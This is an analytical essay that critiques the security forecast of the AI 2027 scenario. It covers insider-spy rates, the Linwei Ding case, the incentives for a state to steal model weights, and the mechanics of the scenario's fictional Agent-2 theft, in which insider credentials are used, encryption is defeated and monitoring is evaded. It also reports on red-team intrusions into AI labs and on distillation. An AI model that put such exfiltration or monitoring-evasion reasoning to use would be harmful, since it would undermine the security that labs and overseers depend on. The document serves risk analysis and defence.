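In their own grading of the scenario, the authors put measurable progress at 65%, and later 75%, of the scenario's speed, which gives an idea of the size of the effect. AI 2027 was published in April 2025 and places the theft 22 months later. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the theft would happen after 29 months, in September 2027, and at 65% it would happen after 34 months, in February 2028.

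If OpenBrain's security kept improving at its 2026 pace, with no theft to speed it up, it would be between WSL 3.7 and 3.8 in September 2027 and at about 4.0 in February 2028. So the longer delay would just bring the company to the level at which a standard intelligence operation probably fails, which would not be enough against a top-priority operation with a hundred times the budget. In May 2025, Thiergart's group hoped to make SL5 possible by May 2028, which is after both dates.

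Even this modest gain assumes that companies improve their security on a schedule that doesn't depend on how capable their models are. But in the one detailed public example, Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 measures because its models were approaching a capability threshold, and if the models had come a year later, the measures might well have too. Dean also attributes the improvement in 2026 to models becoming more valuable. If capability drives both defence and attack, a delay postpones both and the defenders gain little. They gain most from projects that take a fixed amount of time once a company decides on them, such as building an isolated datacenter, and only if they start before the models make the work urgent.

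Attackers can also use the time. RAND's top grade of attacker prepares over several years, and a longer wait gives attackers more time to recruit employees, tamper with equipment and study the target's network. Some of this work goes out of date, because a company may fix the software flaw that a hacker was saving or replace the system he had broken into. A recruited employee, however, can remain useful for years and gain seniority. Extra time is therefore more useful to attackers who rely on people, as the Chinese operation in the scenario partly does.

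Slower progress also gives a thief longer to copy the weights. At 65% of the scenario's speed, Agent-2 would stay useful for about nine months after the theft instead of six, so a thief could spend more than Dean's two months copying it. For example, a cap of 2 TB a month would prevent a thief from copying an 8 TB model in two months but not in four. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought it plausible that the events of 2027 would unfold up to five times more slowly than in their story. At that pace, a company could satisfy Dean's definition of WSL4 and still lose a model while it was useful.

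The 65% and 75% figures cover many measurable quantities, but Agent-2 is worth stealing mainly because it speeds up research, and that capability may not be delayed at all. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the extra speed due to AI, then AI alone had raised the overall pace to about 1.8 times normal. The scenario assumes that algorithms account for half of progress, so this corresponds to a progress multiplier of around 2.6, compared with 2 for the latest version of Agent-1 and 3 for Agent-2. This rough calculation rests on one uncertain estimate for one company, but it suggests that something close to Agent-2 in research value may have existed before the end of 2026.

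In August 2026, Anthropic reported signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating and described an internal model it did not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By November, the company was warning prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, as thezvi reported in *AI #193*. If it meets that definition while its protections still have the scope of ASL-3, its model will be valuable enough to justify a major state operation to steal it, which those protections were not designed to stop.

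## Spies and coerced employees

Anthropic's security standard does not cover the threat from insiders whom a foreign state has compromised. Dean expects the leading American company to have 20 such insiders in December 2026, two months before the theft. They could leak algorithmic secrets from memory, and in the scenario the thieves use an insider's credentials to reach the weights.

### Dean's estimates for the two companies

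Dean counts only "privileged access employees", whose jobs let them see more than 10% of the most useful 20 KB of sensitive information from the past 30 days. That comes to about 340 words a month, so a researcher who closely follows one important project might well qualify. A compromised employee is a member of this group who is actively leaking to the other side, as a spy or under coercion. The percentages below are the compromised employees divided by all those with privileged access:

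| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, privileged access | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| OpenBrain, compromised | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenBrain, rate | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| DeepCent, privileged access | 200 | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| DeepCent, compromised | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
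| DeepCent, rate | 0% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

Dean expects OpenBrain's rate to double by the end of 2026 as intelligence agencies take more interest in AI. China tries harder still in 2027, but OpenBrain restricts access so much that only one spy is left by August. DeepCent locks down earlier and more strictly, and removes its last spy in May.

Dean says he set DeepCent's rate slightly lower because the specialists he polled thought a Chinese project would be harder to infiltrate. But both companies' rates peak at 1%, and in December 2025 DeepCent's is higher. In the table, American intelligence also goes from no sources at DeepCent to ten within a year, an increase Dean doesn't explain.

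The figures are less informative about the theft of weights than they appear, because the definition concerns research information. A server administrator may never see the month's best ideas but could be far more useful to someone stealing the weights than a researcher who does. The table excludes such administrators, along with anyone at a supplier or cloud company.

Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the group that knows Agent-2's full capabilities includes 200 people from OpenBrain. Of these, 140 work on making the models more capable, 25 work on security, monitoring and control, and the rest are executives or safety staff. They also write that the project has "several" spies, often people coerced through family in China. If "several" means three, spies make up 1.2% of the group's 250 researchers and officials, close to Dean's peak rate. The scenario's main text mentions "legions" of spies,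 which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

Dean says his starting rate of 0.5% is roughly consistent with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project, but he gives no source. At that rate, five of the 1,000 would have been spies.

Historians have identified at least four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. A fifth, George Koval, worked at other sites. Five is a reasonable count of the known spies, but they probably weren't all among the 1,000 most important employees. Fuchs was a senior physicist and Hall a very young one, Greenglass was a machinist, and Seborer and Koval were soldiers in technical jobs. If only the two physicists belong in the top thousand, the rate is 0.2%. Five spies in the whole workforce, which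 exceeded 100,000 at its peak, is a rate below 0.005%.

The true rate may be higher, since these are only the known spies. Historians did not publicly identify Seborer until 2019, more than 70 years after he worked at Los Alamos.

The comparison is also weak because the known atomic spies helped the Soviet Union willingly, mostly out of sympathy with communism, and while it was an American ally. We can infer little from their number about how many people a rival could coerce through their relatives. The Manhattan Project shows that several spies can get into a secret programme that takes security seriously, but we can't use it to determine whether the right rate for an AI company is 0.2%, 0.5% or 1%.

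### The chance of at least one spy

Even a low rate makes a spy likely in a fairly small group. If each of *n* employees has the same probability *p* of being compromised, and the cases are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 200 people, this gives 63% at Dean's starting rate and 87% at his peak rate:

| People with access | 0.36% each | 0.5% each | 1% each |
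|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 22% | 39% |
| 100 | 30% | 39% | 63% |
| 200 | 51% | 63% | 87% |
| 300 | 66% | 78% | 95% |
| 2,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The 0.36% column comes from Dean's poll of about ten security specialists in January 2025. He asked how likely it was that at least one of 200 top AI researchers in an American government project would be a foreign spy or coerced, even if the project selected its staff to avoid this. The answer was 51%, which implies a rate of about 0.36% per person. For a Chinese project, it was 31.7%, or about 0.19% per person.

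The poll modestly supports Dean's estimate. His 0.5% for August 2027 is somewhat above the specialists' rate, but with so few respondents the difference means little. The question also covers spies from any foreign country, so some of the 51% may reflect Russian or other spies who would not help DeepCent. AI security specialists also may not know much about how intelligence services recruit.

The assumption that employees are compromised independently of one another is convenient but probably false. A spy may recruit a colleague, and one flaw in the vetting may let in several people. If compromised employees always came in pairs, a rate of 0.5% would give a project of 200 people a 39% chance of having at least one, rather than 63%, but any project with one would have at least two. An intelligence service that already had a good source might instead stop recruiting to avoid exposure. The same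 average rate would then be spread over more projects, and the chance would be higher than 63%.

### Restricting access and vetting staff

In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain reduces its number of compromised insiders mainly by giving fewer people access. Between December 2026 and April 2027, the group with privileged access shrinks from 2,000 to 300 people, and the number who are compromised falls from 20 to 3, while the rate stays at 1%. From December to August, the number of compromised employees falls by a factor of 20. Restricting access accounts for a factor of ten, and a lower rate accounts for the remaining factor of two.

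OpenBrain would struggle to match this through vetting alone. If it kept all 2,000 people, its checks would have to catch 18 of the 20 compromised employees to leave only two. Even if those checks wrongly flagged only 2% of everyone else, OpenBrain would remove about 40 innocent people along with the 18, so more than two thirds of those removed would be innocent. Real checks are probably much less accurate.

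Vetting also relies on what someone has already done. An employee with a spotless record can become a source next month, if the police visit his parents. Restricting access limits what he can pass on even if nobody suspects him, and it leaves fewer people to watch. In AI 2027, the government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees in August 2027 and so catches the last Chinese spy, which would be much harder with 2,000 suspects. (Dean's supplement has the spy lose access when the group shrinks to 100.)

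Restricting access works less well if a rival state concentrates on the people who still have it. A spy who has worked at the company for years may also be senior enough to keep access through every cut. Dean assumes that China's extra effort and OpenBrain's stricter controls roughly cancel out for a time, but he has no data on this. Even without these effects, a group of 200 at the peak rate would very probably contain a spy, and one spy is enough to leak a secret that a person can memorize.

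Shutting out employees to guard against spies slows research. OpenBrain can exclude most of its staff in 2027 because AI systems do most of their work, but a company that tried the same in 2025 would have crippled itself. Even in June 2027 of the scenario, with 250,000 copies of Agent-3 at work, AI Futures Project estimates that removing the human researchers altogether would slow research by 50%.

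In May 2027, OpenBrain's defence contract gives everyone who works on its models two months to get a security clearance. Most get one, but the company sidelines or dismisses some non-Americans, people with suspect political views, and staff sympathetic to AI safety. One spy still gets through. He isn't a Chinese national, so screening only for Chinese nationality would miss him. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that he might be a blackmail victim, sympathise with the Chinese Communist Party, or believe he is helping some other country.

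Such suspicion has already led to a failed prosecution in the United States. Under the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, the Justice Department prosecuted the scientist Anming Hu over undisclosed links to China. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge then acquitted him, finding that no reasonable reading of the evidence showed he had knowingly broken the disclosure rules. AIP reported that critics accused the department of aggressively prosecuting people who had at worst committed minor administrative offences.

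Treating people with relatives in China as suspects may also make coercion easier. An employee whose family is threatened is less likely to ask his company for help if he expects to lose his job or face prosecution. Dismissing researchers is also risky, because they leave with what they remember and DeepCent would presumably be glad to hire them.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented insider case at a leading AI company is that of Linwei Ding, which Thiergart mentioned in her talk. Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021.

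From May 2022, Ding spent about a year copying confidential files from Google's network to his personal account on Google's cloud service. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000, and at the trial they cited over 2,000 pages. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. A rival could use the files to build better machines for training models, but the department does not mention any model weights among them.

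Within weeks of the first uploads, a Beijing company offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month plus bonuses and stock, according to The Cipher Brief. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Late that year he applied for a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai. While he was in China, an intern scanned his badge at Google to make it look as if he was in the office.

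Google did not detect Ding's unauthorised uploads until December 2023, about a year and a half after they began. By then he had finished most of his copying. He resigned soon afterwards, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. Before Google detected him, he would have had time to pass on many months of algorithmic secrets if he had wanted them.

In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyer had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

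On 20 August, less than seven months after the guilty verdicts, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He had ruled before the trial that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News. But prosecutors did have to prove that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that in June the judge found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. Zhisuan is a Chinese company, and intending to benefit it did not meet the requirement.

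The timing mattered because Ding had copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023, while prosecutors' evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies concerned late 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that nothing at the trial indicated Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The judge thought Ding had at most developed an intent to make money by the end of 2023.

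The seven convictions for theft stood. On 1 September the judge, who called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The prison term was above the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*) but far below the 70 months prosecutors wanted (Soha, *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 to Google and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

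Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department said one of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, had given Zhisuan its first funding. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in the company. Beijing says China's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

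### How real insiders differ from the scenario's

Ding resembles the scenario's spies less than the headlines about him suggest. Nobody appears to have threatened him or his family, and he seems to have acted to benefit his career and his company. If his lawyer was right that he kept the files to himself, he might not count as a compromised employee in Dean's sense, which requires leaking to the other side.

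China's policies may still have influenced Ding. He cited them to investors and applied for public money, so he had reasons to take Google's technology without an intelligence officer asking him to. An employee with such motives may be nearly as useful to China as a spy for obtaining algorithmic secrets, but fits neither of Dean's categories, spies and coerced people. Such an employee would be much less useful for the theft of Agent-2, because the Chinese leadership chooses when it happens and needs insiders who will act on its orders.

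Other known cases also involve people changing employers. Anthony Levandowski took thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project and later became an executive at Uber. In 2020, a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison for what the judge called the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced*. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential information about its Grok models before leaving for OpenAI. Uber and OpenAI are both American companies, and neither case is known to have involved a foreign state or the theft of a leading model's weights.

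These court cases probably overrepresent insiders who steal for their own benefit. Ding stored his employer's secrets on his employer's cloud and pitched a copy of its technology to investors, which a trained spy would be unlikely to do. Someone under coercion has strong reasons to keep quiet, and a government that finds a foreign source may watch him or feed him false information instead of prosecuting him.

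Dean's estimate is hard to refute. He assumes that ten of 1,500 privileged employees at the leading company were already leaking to China by the end of 2025, and a lack of public cases wouldn't disprove this. A run of exposed spies could show that his figure is too low, but evidence that it is too high would have to come from counterintelligence investigations, and governments seldom publish the results.

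## How China steals the weights in the scenario

In the scenario, China's leaders may have only one chance to steal a model's weights. In mid-2026 they have to decide whether to use it on Agent-1 or wait for a better model that will also be better defended.

### Stealing now or waiting

China's decision about when to steal the weights is a stopping problem, in which someone sees a series of opportunities, can take only one, and must decide each time whether to take it or wait for the next. China should steal as soon as the chance of success multiplied by the value of the model it would get is greater than what it can expect to gain by waiting and choosing well later.

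AI Futures Project describes this dilemma without putting numbers on it, so the following example is only illustrative, and its chances of success are invented. The value of a stolen model here is the extra algorithmic research DeepCent could do with it, measured in months of work at ordinary speed. A stolen model is assumed to be useful for six months, because DeepCent is six months behind and would by then have had an equally good model of its own. Agent-1 would raise Chinese research speed by nearly 50%, adding about half a month of research per month. Agent-2 would raise DeepCent's research speed multiplier from about 1.5 to at most 3. By June 2027, Agent-3 might raise it from 3 to 10.

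| Illustrative example | Agent-1, July 2026 | Agent-2, February 2027 | Agent-3, June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra research per month of use | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 7 months |
| Extra research over six months | 3 months | 9 months | 42 months |
| Chance that the theft succeeds | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Expected gain | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 2.1 months |

With these numbers, China should wait and steal Agent-2 instead of Agent-1. Waiting until February would be a mistake only if the chance of success had fallen below 20% by then, which is a steep fall for a period in which OpenBrain's security improves by less than half a level on Dean's scale. The example may also overstate the value of stealing Agent-1, because OpenBrain releases that model to the public in early 2026 and DeepCent can probably get some use out of it without stealing anything.

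It is less clear why China doesn't wait for Agent-3. In the example, waiting until June would be better if the theft then had even a 9% chance of success. When models improve this fast, waiting for the next one almost always looks better, and a thief who keeps waiting may end up with nothing. China does have reasons to act in February. The President has just added security requirements to OpenBrain's contract, so the opportunity may soon disappear, and nobody in Beijing can know how good Agent-3 will be or when it will arrive. But a modest change in what Chinese leaders believe about OpenBrain's future security could move the theft by several months in either direction.

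A state can delay the theft, but it has to start preparing well in advance. In the scenario, China has been infiltrating OpenBrain for years. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it started too late and had not infiltrated the right places.

### The operation and its numbers

The theft happens early one morning in February 2027. The attackers use an insider's credentials to gain administrator control of servers that run Agent-2, and they defeat the hardware encryption that protects the weights. During a routine update, about 25 servers each leak about 4% of a 3 TB checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. AI Futures Project calls it a "smash and grab" because the attackers rely on speed and don't try to keep the theft secret for long.

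The insider may be a willing helper, someone being coerced, or someone who doesn't know the attackers are using his access. An unwitting insider would not be a compromised employee in Dean's sense, so the theft could go ahead even if Dean's estimate of 20 such employees were far too high. Loyalty checks wouldn't find an unwitting insider.

The scenario's figures for the transfer are roughly consistent. Four per cent of 3 TB is 120 GB, which takes two minutes to send at the stated maximum of about 1 GB a second per server. If all 25 servers send at once, they send 25 GB a second, a quarter of what the datacenter can send out.

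The scenario's transfer speeds fit less well with the security forecast. The highest rate in Dean's table is 5 TB a month, and 25 GB a second is about 13,000 times as fast. Even averaged over the full two hours, a 3 TB theft would run at over 200 times Dean's highest rate. His rates suit a slow leak that a company might overlook for weeks, while the scenario depicts a sudden burst. A two-hour theft counts under his definition because it takes less than two months, but the monthly rates help little in judging whether OpenBrain could have stopped it.

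A more serious mismatch is between OpenBrain's defences in the story and the security level Dean gives it. Dean considers restricting fast connections out of datacenters the main challenge of WSL3, and he puts OpenBrain at that level in December 2026. Two months later, its datacenter can still send out about 100 GB a second. In *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland have the company close many of its fast connections only after the theft, which they call a relatively quick fix that does fairly little harm to research. If OpenBrain had already done what Dean expects of a company at WSL3, the theft might have been impossible in this form. A company could therefore have weak defences against states in general and still block this particular theft fairly easily.

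The file is also smaller than Dean's figures imply. They put the leading model at 8 TB in December 2026 and 10 TB in April 2027, or about 9 TB in February if growth is linear. This may be partly because the April figure describes Agent-3, which Kokotajlo and Lifland also put at about 10 TB. The thieves might also have found a copy that stores each weight in fewer bits, but halving the 8 TB file would still leave 4 TB. File size would be an obstacle only if the connection were much slower. At the scenario's speed, each server would have to leak 360 GB of a 9 TB file, which would take six minutes instead of two.

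### From weak defences to a successful theft

A laboratory at SL3 cannot be 95% sure of stopping a state, but China might not attempt a theft, or might attempt one and fail. If there were a 70% chance that China tried and a 50% chance that it then succeeded, the chance of a theft would be 35%. Dean gives neither probability. He writes that he models China as succeeding in early 2027, so he assumes the theft in order to forecast what follows.

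The closest he comes to evidence for the theft is the poll in which 21 of 27 respondents expected a state to steal weights from an American company. The respondents were at a scenario-planning session at an AI security workshop in Berkeley on 16 November 2024. Only three of the 30 people present didn't answer, so they can't have affected the result much. If the respondents were a random sample of security specialists, the share of all specialists who agreed would probably lie between 59% and 89%.

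The respondents had chosen to attend, so they were not a random sample, and they were answering in a session about imagining the future. Dean describes them as security professionals but doesn't give their jobs, so it is unclear how many had worked for an intelligence service or protected weights at a leading laboratory. Those people would know most about whether such a theft is feasible.

The wording makes the result even harder to interpret. Participants could agree, disagree or stay neutral on the statement that a state "will most likely steal" frontier weights before 2030. Someone who put the chance at 55% and someone who put it at 95% could both agree, so 78% agreement does not mean that participants put the chance at 78%. It is also unclear whether stealing an older model or an incomplete copy would count.

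The poll implies little about the chance of a theft by the end of February 2027. For a rough estimate, suppose the chance of a theft before 2030 was 50% and the risk was the same in every month after the poll. The chance by the end of February 2027 would be about 27%. If the chance before 2030 was 80%, it would be about 51%. Both figures cover a theft by any state from any American company, so the chance that China takes the best model from the leading company must be lower. The risk is also unlikely to be constant, because models become more valuable to a thief as they get better at research. If AI advances more slowly than in the scenario, more of the risk would therefore fall towards the end of the decade.

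One good reason to think a theft could be likelier than these figures suggest is that stealing the weights may cost less than OpenBrain spends on computing. RAND's most capable category of attacker has up to $1 billion for an operation, while OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing in 2026. If each operation cost $1 billion and only one in ten succeeded, each success would cost $10 billion, a quarter of OpenBrain's computing bill for that year. A country that can't buy enough good chips at any price could find that worth paying.

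OpenBrain also can't keep Agent-2 in offline storage, because the model is useful only while it is running. By March, copies fill three huge datacenters and two more datacenters are updating the weights, so the company has to keep moving the weights between machines. Real companies also work under pressure to move quickly. According to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, which summarises a report by Vox, David Robinson, who oversaw transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until September 2026, said that time pressure had made it hard for the company to be careful enough, and that the pressure remained even though security had improved.

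The theft in the scenario needs four things to go right on the same morning. The insider's access has to work, the encryption has to fail, the monitoring has to miss the transfer or react too late, and the pieces have to reach China intact. If each had an independent 80% chance, all four would succeed only 41% of the time. This calculation may understate China's chances, because China has had years to prepare and can call off the operation if one part looks doubtful. The scenario also describes only one route, and blocking it would leave open the others on RAND's list of 38 methods.

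China might also decide that the theft isn't worth the consequences. In the scenario, the United States responds with cyberattacks, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. A real Chinese government would have to expect something similar. It already faces threats over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. According to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that sanctions would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that covertly copy American models this way. The response to stolen weights would presumably be harsher. If distillation gives Chinese companies most of what they want, their government has less reason to risk stealing weights.

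Much also depends on whether Chinese leaders consider AI as important as AI 2027 assumes. In the scenario, China commits to the AI race in mid-2026 and recognises the importance of Agent-2 within weeks. A government that saw AI as one useful industry among many might never order a top-priority operation against a laboratory, even a poorly defended one.

A Chinese theft from OpenBrain by early 2027 is reasonable to include in a scenario, but the evidence in the security forecast doesn't show that it is more likely than not. The case that some state will steal a leading American model before 2030 is stronger.

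### How soon OpenBrain finds out

In the story, OpenBrain learns of the theft the same morning, when its Agent-1 monitoring system raises the alarm. But in the more detailed account of the operation, the attackers either fool the live monitoring or switch it off. Both accounts can be true if a separate monitor noticed the transfer, or if Agent-1 found signs of it afterwards, but AI Futures Project doesn't say which happened.

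The alarm doesn't prevent the theft in either case. If all the servers send at full speed, half the file has been stolen after a minute, before anyone could wake an executive. To stop the theft, OpenBrain would need a system that cuts the connection automatically, and would have to tolerate its false alarms.

Dean expects the American government to discover the theft more slowly, within a month. In January 2025 he polled around ten specialists, who gave a 46.9% chance that the government would find out in under a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. He raised this estimate somewhat because the government in the scenario pays closer attention to AI companies. His adjustment is reasonable for the scenario but hard to apply to the real world, where the specialists thought it slightly more likely than not that the government would still be unaware after a month.

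Same-day detection is plausible for this theft because the attackers choose speed over secrecy, and a transfer of 25 GB a second is much easier to spot than a slow leak. The poll, by contrast, covered every way of stealing weights, including thefts designed to stay secret. In the scenario, early detection leads to the retaliation and to tighter security at OpenBrain.

The chance of detection also affects China's original choice. The leadership waits for Agent-2 because it expects to lose its access after one theft. But suppose an attempt on Agent-1 had an even chance of going unnoticed and leaving OpenBrain's security unchanged. In the illustrative example, China could then expect to gain 1.8 months of research from trying to steal Agent-1, plus half of the 3.6 months it could expect from trying to steal Agent-2 later. The total is 3.6 months, the same as it could expect from waiting. This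 slightly overstates the case for stealing early, because DeepCent would gain less from Agent-2 if it already had Agent-1. But if thefts often go unnoticed, as the specialists seemed to think, a first theft in 2026 would make about as much sense as the one in the story.

Real laboratories have a mixed recent record of noticing intruders quickly. In October 2026, red-teamers from a start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's Slack. According to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), which draws on a Washington Post report, they needed less than 12 hours to reach salaries, meeting transcripts and messages about the company's most advanced models. Anthropic said that its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day, but the red-teamers had still read the material.

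The same month, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom it accuses of hiding a recording device behind a television in a room where executives met. The device had been there for days before anyone found it, according to Lebanon24. Neither incident involved moving terabytes of data, which should be easier to notice. But both suggest that a lab can notice an intrusion within hours or days and still be too late to prevent the loss.

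### What a thief needs besides the file

A stolen weights file is useless without chips to run it. The scenario measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip with 80 GB of memory. Holding one copy of a 3 TB model would take at least 38 of these chips. A rich criminal gang could get that many, but China needs thousands of copies working at once to speed up its AI research. AI 2027 gives DeepCent's main site the equivalent of two million H100s by February 2027, enough to make the theft worthwhile.

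The thief also needs to know how the numbers in the file fit together and have software that can run the model efficiently. AI Futures Project assumes that Chinese intelligence has been following OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years and occasionally stealing code, which would supply much of this. But OpenBrain's software runs on Nvidia chips, while DeepCent has a mix of chips, some of which can't use Nvidia's programming tools. DeepCent's engineers have to adapt the code, and their version is slower and fails more often.

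Kokotajlo and Lifland think DeepCent needs about a month to bring its efficiency close to the American level. They expect Agent-2 to do much of the work, which is mostly effort and testing. That sounds optimistic, because DeepCent must get the model running reasonably well before it can help. Even a one-month delay matters, because the model is useful for only about six months. If the work took three months, DeepCent would lose half the benefit, and the theft would do much less to narrow the American lead.

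The stolen copy also starts to go out of date immediately. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, while China has the version from one morning in February. DeepCent can train its copy further, but only with its own data and weaker computers.

Partly because of these requirements, the theft would have mattered less if another country had carried it out. Russian spies in the scenario regularly take algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no major AI project, so it can do little with them. It would have a similar problem with Agent-2. Of the countries that might want to steal the model, China is best placed to use it.

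### Thefts on the public record

As of late November 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading American model. In the best-known leak of weights, somebody posted those of Meta's LLaMA model online in March 2023, within about a week of Meta giving researchers access to them. LLaMA was not the strongest model of its time, and no foreign intelligence service is known to have played a part.

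Criminals have stolen trained models from less prominent organisations. Google's threat intelligence team described several such cases from the second quarter of 2026 in a report published in September. In one, intruders took a medical organisation's own AI model along with its drug research and demanded a ransom, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*. Other victims worked in technology, pharmaceuticals and media. These thefts show that attackers value trained models, but an ordinary company's model is probably much easier to steal than the best model of a laboratory that expects to be a target.

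Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the Google team also found a Chinese state group targeting AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. This is direct evidence that Chinese intelligence wants American AI research, but it isn't evidence that the group has tried to take weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. ITmedia reports distillation attacks on Google's own models, but these collect a model's answers and don't copy its weights.

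The known break-ins at leading laboratories did not reach the weights. Anthropic says that Cathedral reached neither its models' weights nor its code. OpenAI says it has no indication so far that the arrested engineer gained improper access to weights. In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal code repository in less than 72 hours and spent under $3,000 on AI services. Spending that amount is within the range of OC2, the second-lowest of RAND's five grades of attacker.

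Infobae treats these incidents as a sign that the laboratories guard their models closely but secure their offices only as well as any other company does. That is plausible, but the incidents don't show how well the models are protected. Cathedral says it deliberately kept its access to a minimum, and neither team is known to have tried to take the weights. A state operation could start with the same kind of intrusion and spend the next year looking for a way from the office systems to the servers. Cathedral also sells AI security and benefits from alarming findings, so its account warrants some caution.

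American officials' recent public accusations against China have mostly concerned methods other than stealing weights. In September, three federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models. The report attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, but none of its five main findings is about stolen weights. However, the report is mainly about Americans' use of Chinese models, and it has a classified annex.

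If American officials knew of a theft, they might keep it secret to protect their sources or avoid a crisis, and the company would have commercial reasons to stay quiet too. Suppose someone thought there was a 30% chance that a state had already stolen frontier weights, and a 20% chance that the public would know by now if one had. Hearing no news of a theft should lower the 30% estimate only to about 26%.

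## What China can obtain without the weights

Chinese AI companies have stayed within months of the American leaders, and there is no public evidence that they needed a stolen copy of a leading model to keep up. Much of their progress is their own work, but a rival can also obtain a company's algorithmic secrets, which show how it builds its models, or distill a model by training another to imitate its outputs, using the access the company sells. The theft of Agent-2 would make less difference if China could gain much of the same capability in these ways.

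### The forecast for algorithmic secrets

Dean gives OpenBrain the following security levels for secrets:

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, secrets (SSL) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Up to April 2027, these figures are half a level to nearly a full level below his figures for weights. In early 2025 he thought that a fairly amateur attempt might work, such as a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner or a fraudulent email aimed at one employee. He expected companies to change little about their offices and staff through 2026, so at the end of that year an OC3 attacker with $1 million could still get some of the month's best ideas.

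Secrets are hard to guard because they are small enough to remember and because people have to share them. A company can keep its weights on a few servers and let researchers use them without reading them. But engineers have to know a new training method to apply it, so it ends up in code, documents, chat messages and slides, and anyone who changes jobs takes that knowledge with them.

Even the most valuable secrets can be small. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea like the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

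Dean may have overestimated security in 2026. The Hacktron AI researchers who got into OpenAI's code repository that July had roughly the resources of an OC2 attacker, and a company at SSL2 should stop 95% of such attempts. Their success would be unexpected at a company well above SSL2, but it does not prove that OpenAI was below that level, because outsiders don't know how many similar attempts failed or whether the repository held that month's best ideas.

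In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's security improves as much in the four months after December 2026 as in the previous two years. Most of this improvement is presumably a reaction to the theft, so without the theft the company's secrets might stay exposed for much longer.

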